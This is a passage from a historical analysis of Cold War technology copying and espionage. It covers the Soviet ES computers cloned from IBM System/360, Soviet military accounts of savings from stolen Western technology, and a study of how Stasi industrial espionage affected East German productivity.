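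The closest domestic alternative was the Ural family, designed by Bashir Rameev in Penza. Its three models had similar architectures but were only partly compatible, and the fastest ran at 100,000 operations a second. Rameev's institute was also busy getting them into production.

Another option was a Western partner. Talks with French companies failed. In 1969 Rameev, by then a deputy chief designer of the ES program, proposed switching to the designs of ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany. Both companies had based their computers on a design by the American company RCA that closely resembled System/360. Levin calls the choice between these designs and IBM's unimportant because they were so similar.

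The choice of foreign design mattered especially for tacit knowledge, because ICL and Siemens were ready to help with development, while the American embargo limited what IBM could do. The legal transfer of engine know-how from Wright had served Tupolev well in the 1940s, and a similar arrangement might have helped computer factories that had trouble with manufacturing and testing. But the government did not provide the foreign currency in time, and opponents argued that IBM had better software and that Soviet engineers had already done a lot of work on IBM's design. In December 1969 the program's leaders decided to stay with IBM. Rameev left, as did Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister who had supported him. Dorodnitsyn's position is uncertain, since Kuzminskiy reports that he opposed copying System/360 in late 1969.

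### Late, and short of parts

The Soviets planned to start series production in 1970. The first ES-1020 passed its tests in 1971, and series production began in 1972. In August 1973 the CIA judged the program at least three years behind schedule. One reason was a shortage of parts. The agency compared the parts Soviet industry was making with those it would need to build 3,000 ES computers a year, even if they were all the simple ES-1020 type.

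| | Needed for 3,000 computers a year | Soviet output in 1972 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated circuits | 50–60 million | 30–40 million |
| Ferrite-core memory | 6 billion bits | 2 billion bits |
| Magnetic disk units | 10,000 | Negligible |

The computer factories did not even get all of these parts, because the armed forces had first pick of the better circuits. The factories also tested their computers with outdated methods. Programmers found IBM's software harder to adapt than they had expected.

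The CIA mostly blamed poor coordination. As far as it knew, no single authority could make the Soviet ministries and institutes work together. The allies had joined reluctantly because most of them already had licenses to build Western-style computers. Hungary contributed a modified French design, and neither its machine nor Czechoslovakia's was fully compatible with the others.

A domestic architecture would have needed similar circuits, memory and disks, and cooperation among the same ministries. Copying therefore shortened the design work, but the completion date depended on the component factories, as it did with the stolen radar design in the invented fighter example.

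Engineers in Wrocław, Poland, built the ES-1032 with circuits from Texas Instruments instead of the Soviet equivalents, which Przhijalkovskiy rates as half as good. They fitted the processor, memory and input-output channels into one cabinet, while the Soviet ES-1022 and ES-1033 needed three. The Polish machine, finished in 1974, performed 180,000 operations a second, more than twice as many as the ES-1022, finished a year later. The architecture was the same, so the difference came from parts and engineering. The chips do not explain all of it, because the ES-1032 also had better circuit boards and memory. The Soviet military had forbidden foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent, and the Soviet Union never imported the ES-1032.

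### Output, performance and cost

A senior Soviet planner had said the country would produce 12,000 to 15,000 computers of the new generation in 1971–75. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union and its allies built about 1,700 ES computers in those years, some 1,370 of them in the Soviet Union. Even that estimate was too high, as Przhijalkovskiy's published production table shows only 1,025 Soviet and Bulgarian machines up to 1975. Output then rose to about a thousand a year, and the total reached 16,919, not counting East German models.

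The early machines also fell short of their specifications. The ES-1020 performed 15,000 to 17,000 operations a second instead of 20,000, and the ES-1030 60,000 to 70,000 instead of 100,000. Factories typically delivered about a quarter of the planned memory. By 1977 the central processors worked satisfactorily, but components overheated and dust got into the disk drives, which needed long stoppages for maintenance alone. The East German ES-1040 was the exception, and an American manufacturer that examined one considered it highly reliable.

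The program's budget shows no clear saving. In 1967 Dorodnitsyn estimated the cost of developing the ES hardware and software at 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, according to the CIA. The agency put the cost of developing System/360 at $5 billion. The comparison is rough, because the official rate overvalued the ruble and the Soviet figure may have included new factories. But Soviet sources also said that 300,000 people were working on the program in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, when the entire American computer industry employed about 172,000.

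Customers also paid more. An ES-1030 cost 900,000 rubles, or about $1.2 million at the official rate, while a roughly comparable IBM machine cost $250,000. An ES-1020 cost nearly twice as much as the Soviet Minsk-32, which had about the same computing power.

### What copying did save

The CIA's verdict in 1980 was more favorable. It said the Soviets and their allies had eliminated many of the risks of developing a new series, and in some cases had saved labor and time, by following a design that had already succeeded. IBM had shown that System/360 worked as a compatible family and that people would write software for it, neither of which the planners of 1967 could have known about a new family of their own.

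Copying saved the least labor and time on the operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's resources, although planners had expected it to save the most there. Western experts judged that the Soviets and their partners took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Differences between the machines caused many small problems, and young programmers hated the tedious work of translating someone else's code. They also lacked experience in testing large systems and fitting their parts together, which is hard to learn from documents.

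Copying the software could easily have saved several years, because Soviet programmers were years behind IBM's and would probably have taken much longer than IBM to write comparable systems from scratch. Copying the hardware probably saved little time, because the factories would have had to wait for circuits and disks either way.

Users were slow to benefit from the IBM programs. In the mid-1970s most ran old Minsk-32 programs they had rewritten for the new machines. Many IBM programs needed more disk storage than an ES computer had, or suited American institutions better than Soviet ones. The system messages were in English, so some operators needed a dictionary. But compatibility became more useful later. Przhijalkovskiy reports that by the 1980s many users, especially government offices, were running IBM's own operating systems on ES machines.

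Following the West also led the Soviets into at least one design mistake. Western technical journals had praised circuit boards with many layers, and the designers of the large ES-1050 used boards with 12. American designers typically used no more than four for similar circuits, because each extra layer meant more defective boards. The CIA suspected that the Soviets had read the praise but missed the later disappointment. The circuits also ran very hot, and some ES-1050s worked barely or not at all for long periods after installation.

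The CIA's analysts and the ES program's leaders both considered poor components a main reason for the program's troubles. Their agreement makes that explanation more convincing because they had different biases. The agency sent its 1973 report to the officials who controlled American exports, among others, and its production estimates relied partly on émigrés and Western visitors, while Przhijalkovskiy and Levin were defending their life's work.

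### Did copying destroy an independent industry?

Critics often complain that the decision to copy IBM ruined a promising Soviet computer industry. The online post *RYAD* calls the decision a "tremendous blow" to Soviet designers, who then had to chase IBM from a much weaker industrial base.

The copying displaced some domestic computers. Rameev, who had come closest to designing a compatible Soviet family, gave up his post. The Minsk factory stopped making the Minsk-32 by the end of 1975, though it was cheaper than the ES-1020 and users knew it well. Poland had its own successful line, the ODRA, built under a British license. The CIA thought that Soviet pressure to build ES machines was reducing Poland's chances of selling ODRAs elsewhere in Eastern Europe.

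But Soviet computing had not been very independent before the ES computers. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) credits it with real early achievements. In 1951 the Soviet Union became the first country in continental Europe with a working electronic computer that stored its own program. But by 1950 Soviet engineers had also built a punch-card calculator based on an IBM design. Goodman thought that over the following years they did little more than build equivalents of selected Western products, and took longer to do it than the West had.

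Factories also built the domestic lines in small numbers. Przhijalkovskiy counts 454 BESM-6s, 325 of the later Urals, and 3,906 transistor Minsk computers across all models. Factories built 3,828 of the ES-1022 alone, nearly as many as all the transistor Minsks. IBM built over 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. With so few machines of each domestic kind, and so little compatibility between them, few people had reason to write software that others could use.

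Some domestic design continued. Factories made the BESM-6 until 1983, and Lebedev's old institute developed the Elbrus supercomputers. In 1975 the ES computers probably made up less than a fifth of the value of Soviet computer production, and much of the rest was military and industrial equipment. Around 1990, when advanced chips were scarce, the Mikron plant made them only for an Elbrus model, which delayed the last large ES machine.

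Copying IBM ended some domestic commercial lines, but the Soviet Union had no strong independent data-processing industry for it to destroy. A better criticism is that the copying distracted officials from the main problem. Przhijalkovskiy complains that even after the Polish ES-1032 had shown how much depended on components, people in the Soviet Union kept arguing far more about architecture than about how to make better chips.

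### The lag behind IBM

The CIA warned in 1973 that copying would keep the Soviet industry behind. Factories would tend to freeze the design once they had mastered it, and IBM had already replaced System/360 with the improved System/370. The dates of later ES machines show that the lag grew.

| | First Western production | ES computers | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System/360 architecture | 1964–65 | 1972 | 7–8 years |
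| System/370 architecture | 1970–71 | About 1978–79 | About 8 years |
| Chips for main memory | 1971 | About 1980 in Soviet models | About 9 years |
| Gate arrays | 1976 | 1988, prototype only | 12 years |
| 370/XA architecture | Early 1980s | 1995, partly, in a single machine | More than 10 years |

Gate arrays are chips with a standard grid of logic elements, which a manufacturer can wire in different ways. They allowed computer makers to build faster and smaller machines. Soviet chipmakers had long resisted making them because they saw no profit in producing hundreds of different types in small quantities. The ES-1087, the first ES computer to use gate arrays, passed its tests in 1988, but the factory in Penza refused to put it into production, saying it lacked the money and equipment.

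The first two lags resulted largely from the timing of the copying. After waiting for IBM to release System/370, the program's designers discussed a compatible series in July 1972 and finished the main Soviet models five or six years later, in 1977 and 1978. IBM had taken about six years to get from System/360 to System/370. At that pace, the Soviets could expect to finish copying one generation only after IBM had started selling the next.

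The later increase had more to do with chips. Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu and Hitachi in Japan also built computers compatible with System/370. Przhijalkovskiy notes that Amdahl and Fujitsu were using gate arrays from 1976, before IBM did. These companies also had to wait for IBM's architecture, but they had access to good components, so they could build faster machines around it. Copying an architecture made the Soviets late with IBM's new features, but it didn't force them to use inferior circuits.

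In 1980 the CIA estimated that the Soviets had been about seven years behind in the mid-1970s, and that the lag would grow until Soviet users in the late 1980s had machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. It also noted that the Soviet bloc had committed itself to IBM's architecture. As users accumulated programs and training for that architecture, switching to another design would have become more expensive every year.

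The Moscow factory that made the large ES computers stopped production in 1995. According to Przhijalkovskiy, about 1,500 users replaced their ES machines with cheap second-hand IBM ones, and Russian companies helped customers move their old ES software to newer IBM systems.

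## What the Soviet military recorded as saved by Western technology, 1976–1985

In the mid-1970s the Soviet ministry that built the large ES computers requested technical documents on three models of IBM's System/370, and the KGB was assigned to get them. The request went through the Military Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials), which coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons. The commission also kept yearly accounts of what such material had saved. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985), a white paper released by US defense secretary Caspar Weinberger that September, made a summary of these accounts public.

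The white paper named no authors, but Robert Gates, who was in charge of analysis at the CIA, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) that they worked there. He sent copies to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and to a Senate aide, among others. *Pentagon sheds light on how West's technology ends up in Soviet weapons* (Grier, 1985) reported that Pentagon officials wanted tighter export controls, while the Commerce Department worried about lost trade. So the Americans who published the Soviet figures had a reason to want them large.

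### How the commission kept its accounts

American intelligence analysts described the procedure in a secret estimate of November 1984, which the National Archives has since released with many redactions. Institutes and design bureaus in 12 industries read published Western literature and requested whatever would help their projects. A clearing house called the Technical Center compiled and ranked the requests for the commission to approve.

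Each request stated what the engineers wanted, how urgently they needed it, and where collectors might find it and how much they could spend. For example, three ministries jointly asked for samples of a digital memory for a cruise missile computer, with the highest priority and a spending limit of 170,000 rubles. The commission assigned requests to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), civilian bodies such as the Ministry of Foreign Trade, or East European services.

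Collectors sent what they obtained to the Technical Center, which passed it on to the ministries. Every institute and design bureau had to report each month on the results. The commission's annual report to the country's leaders gave totals for documents, hardware and rubles saved. The intelligence services received copies.

The engineers who had asked for an item therefore helped to judge its value, and a low figure might have made their next request harder to justify. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, part of a National Academies panel's 1987 review of American export controls, warned that officials might have inflated the program's successes. The white paper agreed that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate, but it considered these figures conservative. The accounts mostly covered running costs such as salaries, left out capital costs, and counted a recurring saving only once.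 For instance, fiberglass technology for submarine air tanks saved 20 million rubles a year, but the commission counted the saving only in the year the Soviets acquired the technology. These rules lower the total, but they would not stop an engineer from overstating an item's value.

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel and engineer who evaluated the stolen technology, exposed the records. In 1981 he gave French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, some 4,000 documents (Weiss, *Duping the Soviets*) or 4,000 pages (Oleson 2024, *Farewell Dossier*). That July, President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him and offered to share the material, which included reports on the program's goals and results and the names of more than 200 KGB officers who collected technology abroad. The Soviets had executed Vetrov by the time the white paper appeared. It did not mention him, but the National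 Academies panel identified his papers as a source for it.

### What the Soviets recorded

Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests. They obtained over 400,000 technical documents and more than 30,000 pieces of hardware, according to the white paper. Soviet engineers used about a fifth of the documents and half of the hardware to improve weapons and equipment. The Soviets rated only 5 to 10% of the requests they met as most significant for military research, and the intelligence services and their East European partners were responsible for about 90% of those.

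The commission recorded savings of 1.4 billion rubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980. Annual savings doubled over that period, to about 400 million rubles in 1980. The industry that made armor and electro-optics saved the most, almost a fifth of the total, although Soviet tanks were already about as good as Western ones or better. Skilled designers could evidently make good use of foreign ideas even where they were not behind.

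Well over 4,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology in the late 1970s, and over 5,000 a year in the early 1980s. The white paper's main text gives rough numbers for each kind of benefit.

| Effect of Western technology | Projects a year |
| --- | --- |
| Raised the technical level | Several thousand |
| Eliminated or shortened a phase | More than a thousand |
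| Started new research | Several hundred |
| Redirected the technical approach | About a hundred |

Most projects produced something better, and perhaps a quarter finished a phase sooner or skipped one. American analysts considered the new and redirected projects the most valuable because they let the Soviets avoid major dead ends.

When Western material shortened research, it saved up to two years on projects already well under way and up to five on projects at an early stage, which had more work left to skip. For example, Western documents cut two years from research on a new generation of munitions fuzes.

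### The F-18 radar

The largest saving that the white paper describes in detail came from documents on the fire-control radar of the F-18, then a new American fighter. This type of radar finds targets and directs weapons at them. The Soviet aviation and radar industries estimated that the documents had saved them about five years of development and 35 million rubles, or $55 million by the American conversion. The white paper put the labor saved at probably more than a thousand man-years.

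Soviet engineers used the documents as the technical basis for "look-down/shoot-down" radars in their latest fighters. Such a radar can detect a low-flying aircraft that echoes from the ground would otherwise hide. The Soviets said they had adopted American methods of designing components, mapping terrain and sharpening the radar's resolution in real time. They also took American fast-Fourier-transform algorithms, which quickly separate a signal into its frequencies. This helps distinguish a moving aircraft from the ground because the aircraft's motion shifts the frequency of its echo.

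Together with documents on the F-14, another American fighter, the papers also prompted two long-term projects to design a new radar-guided missile from scratch. They helped engineers write specifications for equipment to counter both fighters' radars, too. The Soviets might not otherwise have started some of this work, so it improved their weapons but added to their research costs.

The five-year estimate came from the industries that had received the documents, and the white paper does not give a date by which they would have finished the radar without them. Five years also seems to have been a common estimate. The white paper credits William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft who worked for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981, with advancing Soviet technology by about five years, which may partly be the same saving. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*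 (1984) gives five years for a smuggled shipment of American VAX computers, about half of which got through.

Even so, a large saving on the radar is plausible, because the Soviets were well placed to use the documents. The 1984 estimate rated them about equal to the Americans in radar overall but behind in digital techniques, which the F-18 papers covered. The American algorithms would have been of little use without fast enough chips, and the analysts expected the Soviets to focus next on obtaining microprocessors and integrated circuits for processing radar data.

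### Why weapons took as long to build as before

According to the white paper, Western technology allowed the Soviets to field more sophisticated weapons, but despite the savings in research, the basic time for fielding them "remains about the same".

The likely explanation is that most of the research the Soviets skipped would not have delayed their weapons. Analysts wrote in the 1984 estimate that Soviet designers chose a weapon's main technologies when they began developing it, and preferred proven ones. They were unlikely to start a program whose success depended on a future theft. If useful documents arrived after development began, engineers usually saved them for the next model. The analysts therefore thought it typically took five to ten years to field an important technology in a weapon after acquiring it, though some recent cases had taken only two or three.

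Much of that time went into engineering and manufacturing, which documents did little to speed up. For a complex new space system, the estimate was seven to 12 years from the decision to develop it to the first flight test, including five to seven after designers had frozen the technology. According to the white paper, the Soviets' main weakness was turning a device into useful equipment that factories could mass-produce. They were better at basic research and applied science. Stolen research results therefore helped most at the stage where Soviet institutes were already strong.

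The Soviets took especially long to build an aircraft using plans for the American C-5A transport. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) says that Soviet intelligence is believed to have obtained the plans early in the C-5A's development. The C-5A first flew in 1968, and the Soviets were still developing their own aircraft of that type in 1982. The CIA thought the plans had contributed significantly to the Soviet aircraft, although they were by then out of date.

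But espionage could still have saved time even if the schedule did not change, because the weapons were becoming more complex. Soviet design bureaus brought out new and modernized models in cycles. If a Soviet-designed radar was not ready for one fighter, it could have gone into a later version. Stolen documents could give the Soviets a better radar several years sooner, even though each fighter appeared on its usual date. If a domestic radar was nearly ready, however, the documents saved very little time. The published records do not show how far along the domestic radar was.

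### Did the program pay for itself?

The commission reserved about half a billion rubles a year for buying Western documents and sample hardware, or about 2.5 billion over five years. It recorded 1.4 billion as saved, so at face value the program lost money.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, though. The half billion was the amount available, and collectors may have spent much less, since they met only about a third of the requests each year. The savings figure covered only part of what they acquired and excluded the value of better weapons, the most common benefit. But the purchase fund apparently did not pay for the spies or for the engineers who adapted the material, and the KGB's technology directorate alone had about 1,000 officers.

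The dollar figures are harder to compare than the ruble figures because the white paper converts them in different ways. It values the half-billion-ruble purchase fund at $1.4 billion, based on purchasing power. It also reports that two ministries saved almost half a billion rubles, but values this at $800 million, based on the cost of equivalent research. These conversions imply about $2.80 per ruble for the fund and about $1.60 per ruble for the savings. A congressional source told Grier that such conversions were tricky and that the real dollar value might be much lower. Grier's article gave the size of the purchase fund as the annual saving.

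In December 1984, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Western technology had saved the Soviets "far in excess of $100 billion" in military research and development. It attributed this figure to conservative estimates presented to Congress, but named no witness and gave no method or starting date. The $100 billion is some 45 times the 1.4 billion rubles recorded for 1976–80, which come to about $2.2 billion at the white paper's rate for research.

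Counting a longer period and including the costs missing from the Soviet accounts would close some of that gap. The claimed figure may also include what Western countries spent developing the technology. That would greatly overstate the saving, because the Soviets would not necessarily have paid to repeat every Western project.

Estimates of savings depend heavily on the method used. In 1982 NASA published measurements of how the space shuttle's surface heated up on two flights. In 1984 it estimated that these data could save the Soviets $750 million in research and development, more than the $640 million the Soviets recorded for all the acquisitions they counted in 1980. Collecting such data independently would have required expensive tests, but a program on a tight budget might have accepted cruder data or done without.

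In 1987, the National Academies panel wrote that the United States had no persuasive analysis of what Western technology was worth to Soviet research or how many rubles it had saved. The Pentagon had commissioned a study to supply one, but the panel found the study's methods and conclusions unconvincing. The $100 billion figure therefore has no visible support, and the 1.4 billion rubles figure is better treated as what Soviet officials reported than as a measurement.

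### Copied chips

Most Soviet integrated circuits had a Western original, according to the white paper. The KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified Intel 8080A, and its makers worked the American part number into its name. Two other circuit families were direct copies of a Texas Instruments series, and the Soviets had used them in missiles and other military systems since the mid-1970s. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes CIA director William Casey as saying in 1984 that all Soviet single-chip circuits were copies, down to the flaws in some of the American samples.

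American analysts expected this copying to slow down. Soviet engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections on each new chip, work out how they fitted together, and then master the complex process for making it. They would need better Western equipment and much more time per circuit, so the Soviet Union would fall further behind.

The National Academies panel considered the copying of dense chips generally unproductive. The manufacturing process mattered most, and engineers could not learn it just by examining a finished chip. American companies needed great care and considerable time to set up production even at their own foreign subsidiaries, with full access to the equipment and every detail of the process. Soviet factories had much less access to both. According to the 1984 estimate, analysts often put Soviet yields of military chips at 5 to 10%, so at least nine out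 of ten were faulty.

Manufacturing equipment helped the Soviets more. In about ten years they acquired over 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, much of it illegally through dummy companies and falsified export licenses. The white paper attributes most Soviet progress in microelectronics to this equipment, and estimates that the Western lead shrank from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in 1985.

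That may be too generous to the Soviets. The National Academies panel thought they were about five to ten years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and saw no sign that they were catching up. According to Weiss, Roald Sagdeev, who had advised Mikhail Gorbachev on science, later wrote that the country had been 15 years behind in computers and microelectronics. A factory full of imported machines could make the generation of chips they were designed for, but it would need new machines to make the next generation, and would have to import those too unless Soviet industry learned to build its own.

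### The shuttle documents and Buran

The Soviet space shuttle, Buran, looked so much like the American one that many people took it for a direct copy. The Soviets collected NASA reports and contractors' studies on the American shuttle's airframe, materials, flight computers and engines, and the white paper credits these with saving millions of rubles and years of research and testing. In the 1984 estimate, analysts saw clear evidence that the Soviets had intended to copy the American system.

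The analysts estimated that well over half of what Soviet intelligence services acquired about space was unclassified. The Space Review's *Theft, the sincerest form of flattery* concludes that the shuttle information apparently came from commercial databases. The Soviets still paid for some of the information. The commission approved more than 50,000 rubles for documents on the orbiter's control system.

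Buran also flew very differently from the American shuttle. The two had a similar outer shape, but Buran carried no heavy rocket engines in its tail. Soviet engineers had been slow to develop liquid-hydrogen engines like the American shuttle's, and the 1984 estimate describes problems with the fuel and its handling. Reports on the American airframe could not have solved those problems. If engine development determined the schedule, the reports did little to bring the first flight forward.

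Buran made its only orbital flight in 1988, seven years after the first American shuttle flight. Copying had made it cheaper to develop, but The Space Review calls it a white elephant because it had no effective mission and was too expensive for the Soviet Union to operate. When the Soviets began collecting documents on the American shuttle, the Americans had not yet learned how much it would cost, so the documents did not warn of the expense.

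### Planted designs

Vetrov's papers also gave the CIA a list of what the Soviets still wanted. In January 1982 Gus Weiss, of Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed to Casey that the agency supply some of those items, altered to look genuine on arrival and fail later. Weiss writes that Casey liked the idea and that the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon carried it out with help from American companies.

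Weiss describes the results as a great success. He writes that doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment, faulty turbines were installed in a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defense. He adds that the Soviet shuttle was a design NASA had rejected. That claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence that the Soviets had studied and meant to copy the shuttle NASA built.

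The only sources for most of this are Weiss and the magazine report he cites. He was well placed to know about the plan, but he had also proposed it, and he offers no Soviet account of the damage. The evidence for the best-known story is even weaker. Thomas Reed, another official in the Reagan administration, claimed that sabotaged electronics had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. The Space Review repeats this as an allegation and says it seems far-fetched.

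The evidence for Vetrov's leak and the losses that followed is much stronger. In 1983 alone, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviet citizens, many of them attached to the Ministry of Foreign Trade, according to the white paper. Weiss says the Farewell papers led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 intelligence officers and their sources, which caused the KGB's technology collection in Europe to collapse. A program that depended on a steady supply of foreign documents could lose much of it within a few months.

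The Soviets were also vulnerable to planted designs. Their design teams trusted American engineering data more than their own, and the 1984 estimate indicates that they spent little or no effort checking it. This trust helped them use stolen data quickly. Weiss reasoned that his plan would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then have to doubt everything else they had collected. They could keep using unchecked data and risk failures, or repeat some of the tests they had hoped to skip.

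## East German industrial espionage and productivity, 1970–1989

The Soviet commission's savings figures came from the people who used the stolen material. East German records allow a more independent estimate, because they show both what spies sent home and how productive the country's industries were afterward. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) found that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. But computers and electronics, the industry that received the most stolen information, still fell further behind the West.

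### The Stasi's register

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, ran a foreign intelligence service as well as the secret police. Almost half of its agents in the West were stealing scientific and technical secrets, according to the historian Kristie Macrakis in *Seduced by Secrets* (2008). The foreign service destroyed most of its files as the state collapsed, but an electronic register called SIRA survived by luck. It lists the date, the source's code name and some keywords for each item an informant delivered, but does not include the item itself.

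In a June 2017 draft, Glitz and Meyersson counted 189,725 scientific and technical items from 2,968 informants. Half of the informants delivered four items or fewer, while the most prolific, at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344. The economists assigned the most common keywords to 16 industries, so an item with the keyword "IBM" counted toward computers and electronics. They matched 151,627 items to at least one industry, about two-thirds of them to computers and electronics. Military technology and aerospace were not among the 16, so the study leaves out most of the benefit to weapons. It also leaves out whatever the Soviet Union gained from material the Stasi passed on.

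### How the study measured productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. If two factories have equally large workforces and equally valuable machines, the one with better methods or better products has the higher TFP. The economists calculated its growth as

TFP growth = growth in output per worker − 0.33 × growth in capital per worker,

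where 0.33 is a standard assumption about capital's share of output. If output per worker rises by 5% and capital per worker by 6%, TFP grows by about 3%.

East German statistics have a bad reputation, but the economists used figures that another researcher had compiled from confidential internal documents, which officials had less reason to falsify than published ones. Lower-level officials could still have deceived their superiors. In 1985, East German buyers negotiated for about 50,000 South Korean memory chips that would carry an East German maker's name. One buyer let slip to the sellers that the main purpose was to save face before the Politburo, the country's ruling committee.

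### Linking stolen information to productivity

The economists then tested whether the productivity gap narrowed more where more stolen information had recently arrived. For each industry, they compared the items received over three years with the change in the gap over the next three:

change in gap = ρ × (stolen items per €1 million of output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × (starting gap) + industry effect + year effect + error.

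The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German TFP, so a change of 0.01 in the gap is about a 1% change in the ratio. The patent gap is a proxy for each country's own research, and the starting gap controls for the tendency of laggards to catch up. The industry effects control for lasting differences between industries, and the year effects control for events that affected all industries at once.

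Glitz and Meyersson estimated ρ at −0.049, where a negative value means that stolen information narrowed the gap. A one-standard-deviation increase in the inflow (1.4 items per million euros of output) therefore narrowed the gap by about 6.9 percentage points over three years.

The Stasi did not place its spies at random, however. If it sent them to industries that were about to catch up anyway, the regression would overstate the effect of espionage. The economists tried to correct for this in two ways. One used only informants who were already active in 1970, before later priorities could have influenced where they worked. The other used the drop in information after productive informants stopped reporting, often presumably because they had retired or changed jobs. Both produced larger estimated effects, with ρ at −0.066 and −0.121 respectively.

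They also checked whether East German spying had narrowed the productivity gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which received none of the material, and found no significant narrowing for any of them. When they analyzed the two Germanys separately, the inflow was followed by faster productivity growth in the East and had no clear effect in the West.

The estimate is uncertain partly because the 240 observations cover only 16 industries and overlapping three-year periods, so they provide less independent evidence than 240 separate observations would. With yearly data, ρ shrinks to −0.031, which could easily be due to chance under the stricter of two significance tests. Favored industries also received smuggled machines and purchased know-how, which official trade statistics would have missed. If these arrived along with the documents, some of the effect attributed to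 the documents may have come from the machines and know-how.

### Why the published figures differ

To get a total, the economists simulated East German productivity with the inflow of information set to zero. According to the June 2017 draft, West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989, which put the East at 35% of the Western level. Lowering that 35% by 13.3% gives 30%.

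Some other figures come from earlier versions of the study, including an August 2017 working paper by Meyersson and Glitz. Others come from two 2020 summaries, *Stealing trade secrets* by the American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, and *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* by ITIF, a Washington think tank. The last column of the table converts each figure to the measure used in the published study.

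| Version | Figure given | Fall in East-to-West ratio without espionage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glitz and Meyersson, June 2017 | Gap 6.3 percentage points larger | 5.9% |
| Meyersson and Glitz, August 2017 | Gap 9.5% larger | 8.7% |
| ITIF, January 2020, citing the working paper | East German productivity 10.3% lower | 10.3% |
| Glitz and Meyersson, April 2020 | East-to-West ratio 13.3% lower | 13.3% |
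| American Economic Association, April 2020 | Productivity about 15% higher with espionage | About 13% |

The last two rows describe the same result, because reducing a number by 13.3% and then increasing what is left by 15.3% gives the original number. A later summary, ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), says the difference would have been "more than 13 percent larger", which confuses the two percentages.

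The 6.3 percentage points are also misleading. The figure comes from a change of 0.061 in the logarithm of the West-to-East productivity ratio, which means the ratio would be 6.3% larger without espionage. The draft gives the actual gap as 189%, meaning that West German productivity was 189% higher, so the gap without espionage would be about 207%, not the 195% a reader would get by adding 6.3 percentage points.

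The estimate also more than doubled between June 2017 and publication, but the regression result hardly changed. Each standard deviation of information narrowed the productivity gap by 6.6 points in a December 2016 draft by Glitz and Meyersson, 6.9 in June 2017 and 7.3 in the published version. Most of the increase therefore probably came from the simulation. In June 2017 the economists used a smaller effect, taken from a regression on East German growth alone, and assumed that without spies the country would have done more research of its own. Other reasonable choices could double the total, so the 13.3% is less certain than it looks.

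### The effect in years of growth

The published result can be expressed as years of ordinary productivity growth. A ratio 13.3% lower is a change of −ln(1 − 0.133) = 0.143 in the logarithm. In the June 2017 draft, East German TFP grew by an average of 4.6% every three years, or about 0.0153 a year in logarithms. So

0.143 ÷ 0.0153 ≈ 9.3 years.

Without espionage, East German industry in 1989 would have been about as productive as it actually was around 1980, a lag of about nine years. With the June 2017 estimate, the lag is four years (0.061 ÷ 0.0153).

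The nine years gained are years of slow growth, averaged across industries from food to electronics, and gaining them took the Stasi two decades of spying. Because the figure is an average, it does not mean that any particular product arrived nine years sooner. The calculation also uses a growth rate that espionage had already raised, so East Germany, working alone from 1989, would probably have needed more than nine years to make up the difference.

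### Which information helped

Most of the gain came from a small number of items. From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received, and it rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". In the June 2017 draft, each of these narrowed the gap about 70 times as much as the average item. Items rated "valuable", the second-best grade, had no clear effect, while some of those rated low did. Even so, the large effect of the best items suggests that the Stasi could have done without most of the rest.

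Stolen information also helped more in industries that were already close to the Western level. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the starting gap.

| Starting gap with West Germany | Effect of stolen information (ρ) |
| --- | --- |
| Smallest quarter | −0.388 |
| Second quarter | −0.128 |
| Third quarter | −0.065 |
| Largest quarter | −0.032, not statistically significant |

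The economists attribute this pattern to absorptive capacity, but the −0.388 should be treated with some caution. East German productivity was always below the West's except in food, petroleum and utilities, so these industries probably make up much of the quarter with the smallest productivity gap. Their apparent closeness to the West depends partly on how statisticians converted East German prices. The decline across the other three quarters is more convincing.

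The Stasi sent most of its information to electronics, where each item helped relatively little because the industry had one of the larger gaps. Electronics still gained a lot in total because it received so much information.

Espionage also seems to have displaced domestic research. An increase of one standard deviation in the inflow of information was followed by a drop of about 0.16 East German patent applications per million euros of output, equal to half the average rate. In the June 2017 simulation, extra domestic research would have offset about a quarter of the productivity lost by giving up espionage. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, however, because engineers who adapt a foreign design may work just as hard as before but produce less that they can patent.

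### What the program cost

In its 2020 summary, ITIF reports a return of more than 500 to 1, with an €11 million program creating €5.8 billion in gains. The €11 million appears to be the foreign intelligence service's yearly operating budget, which its last head reported to a parliamentary committee in the 1990s. It would not include the cost of absorbing the technology.

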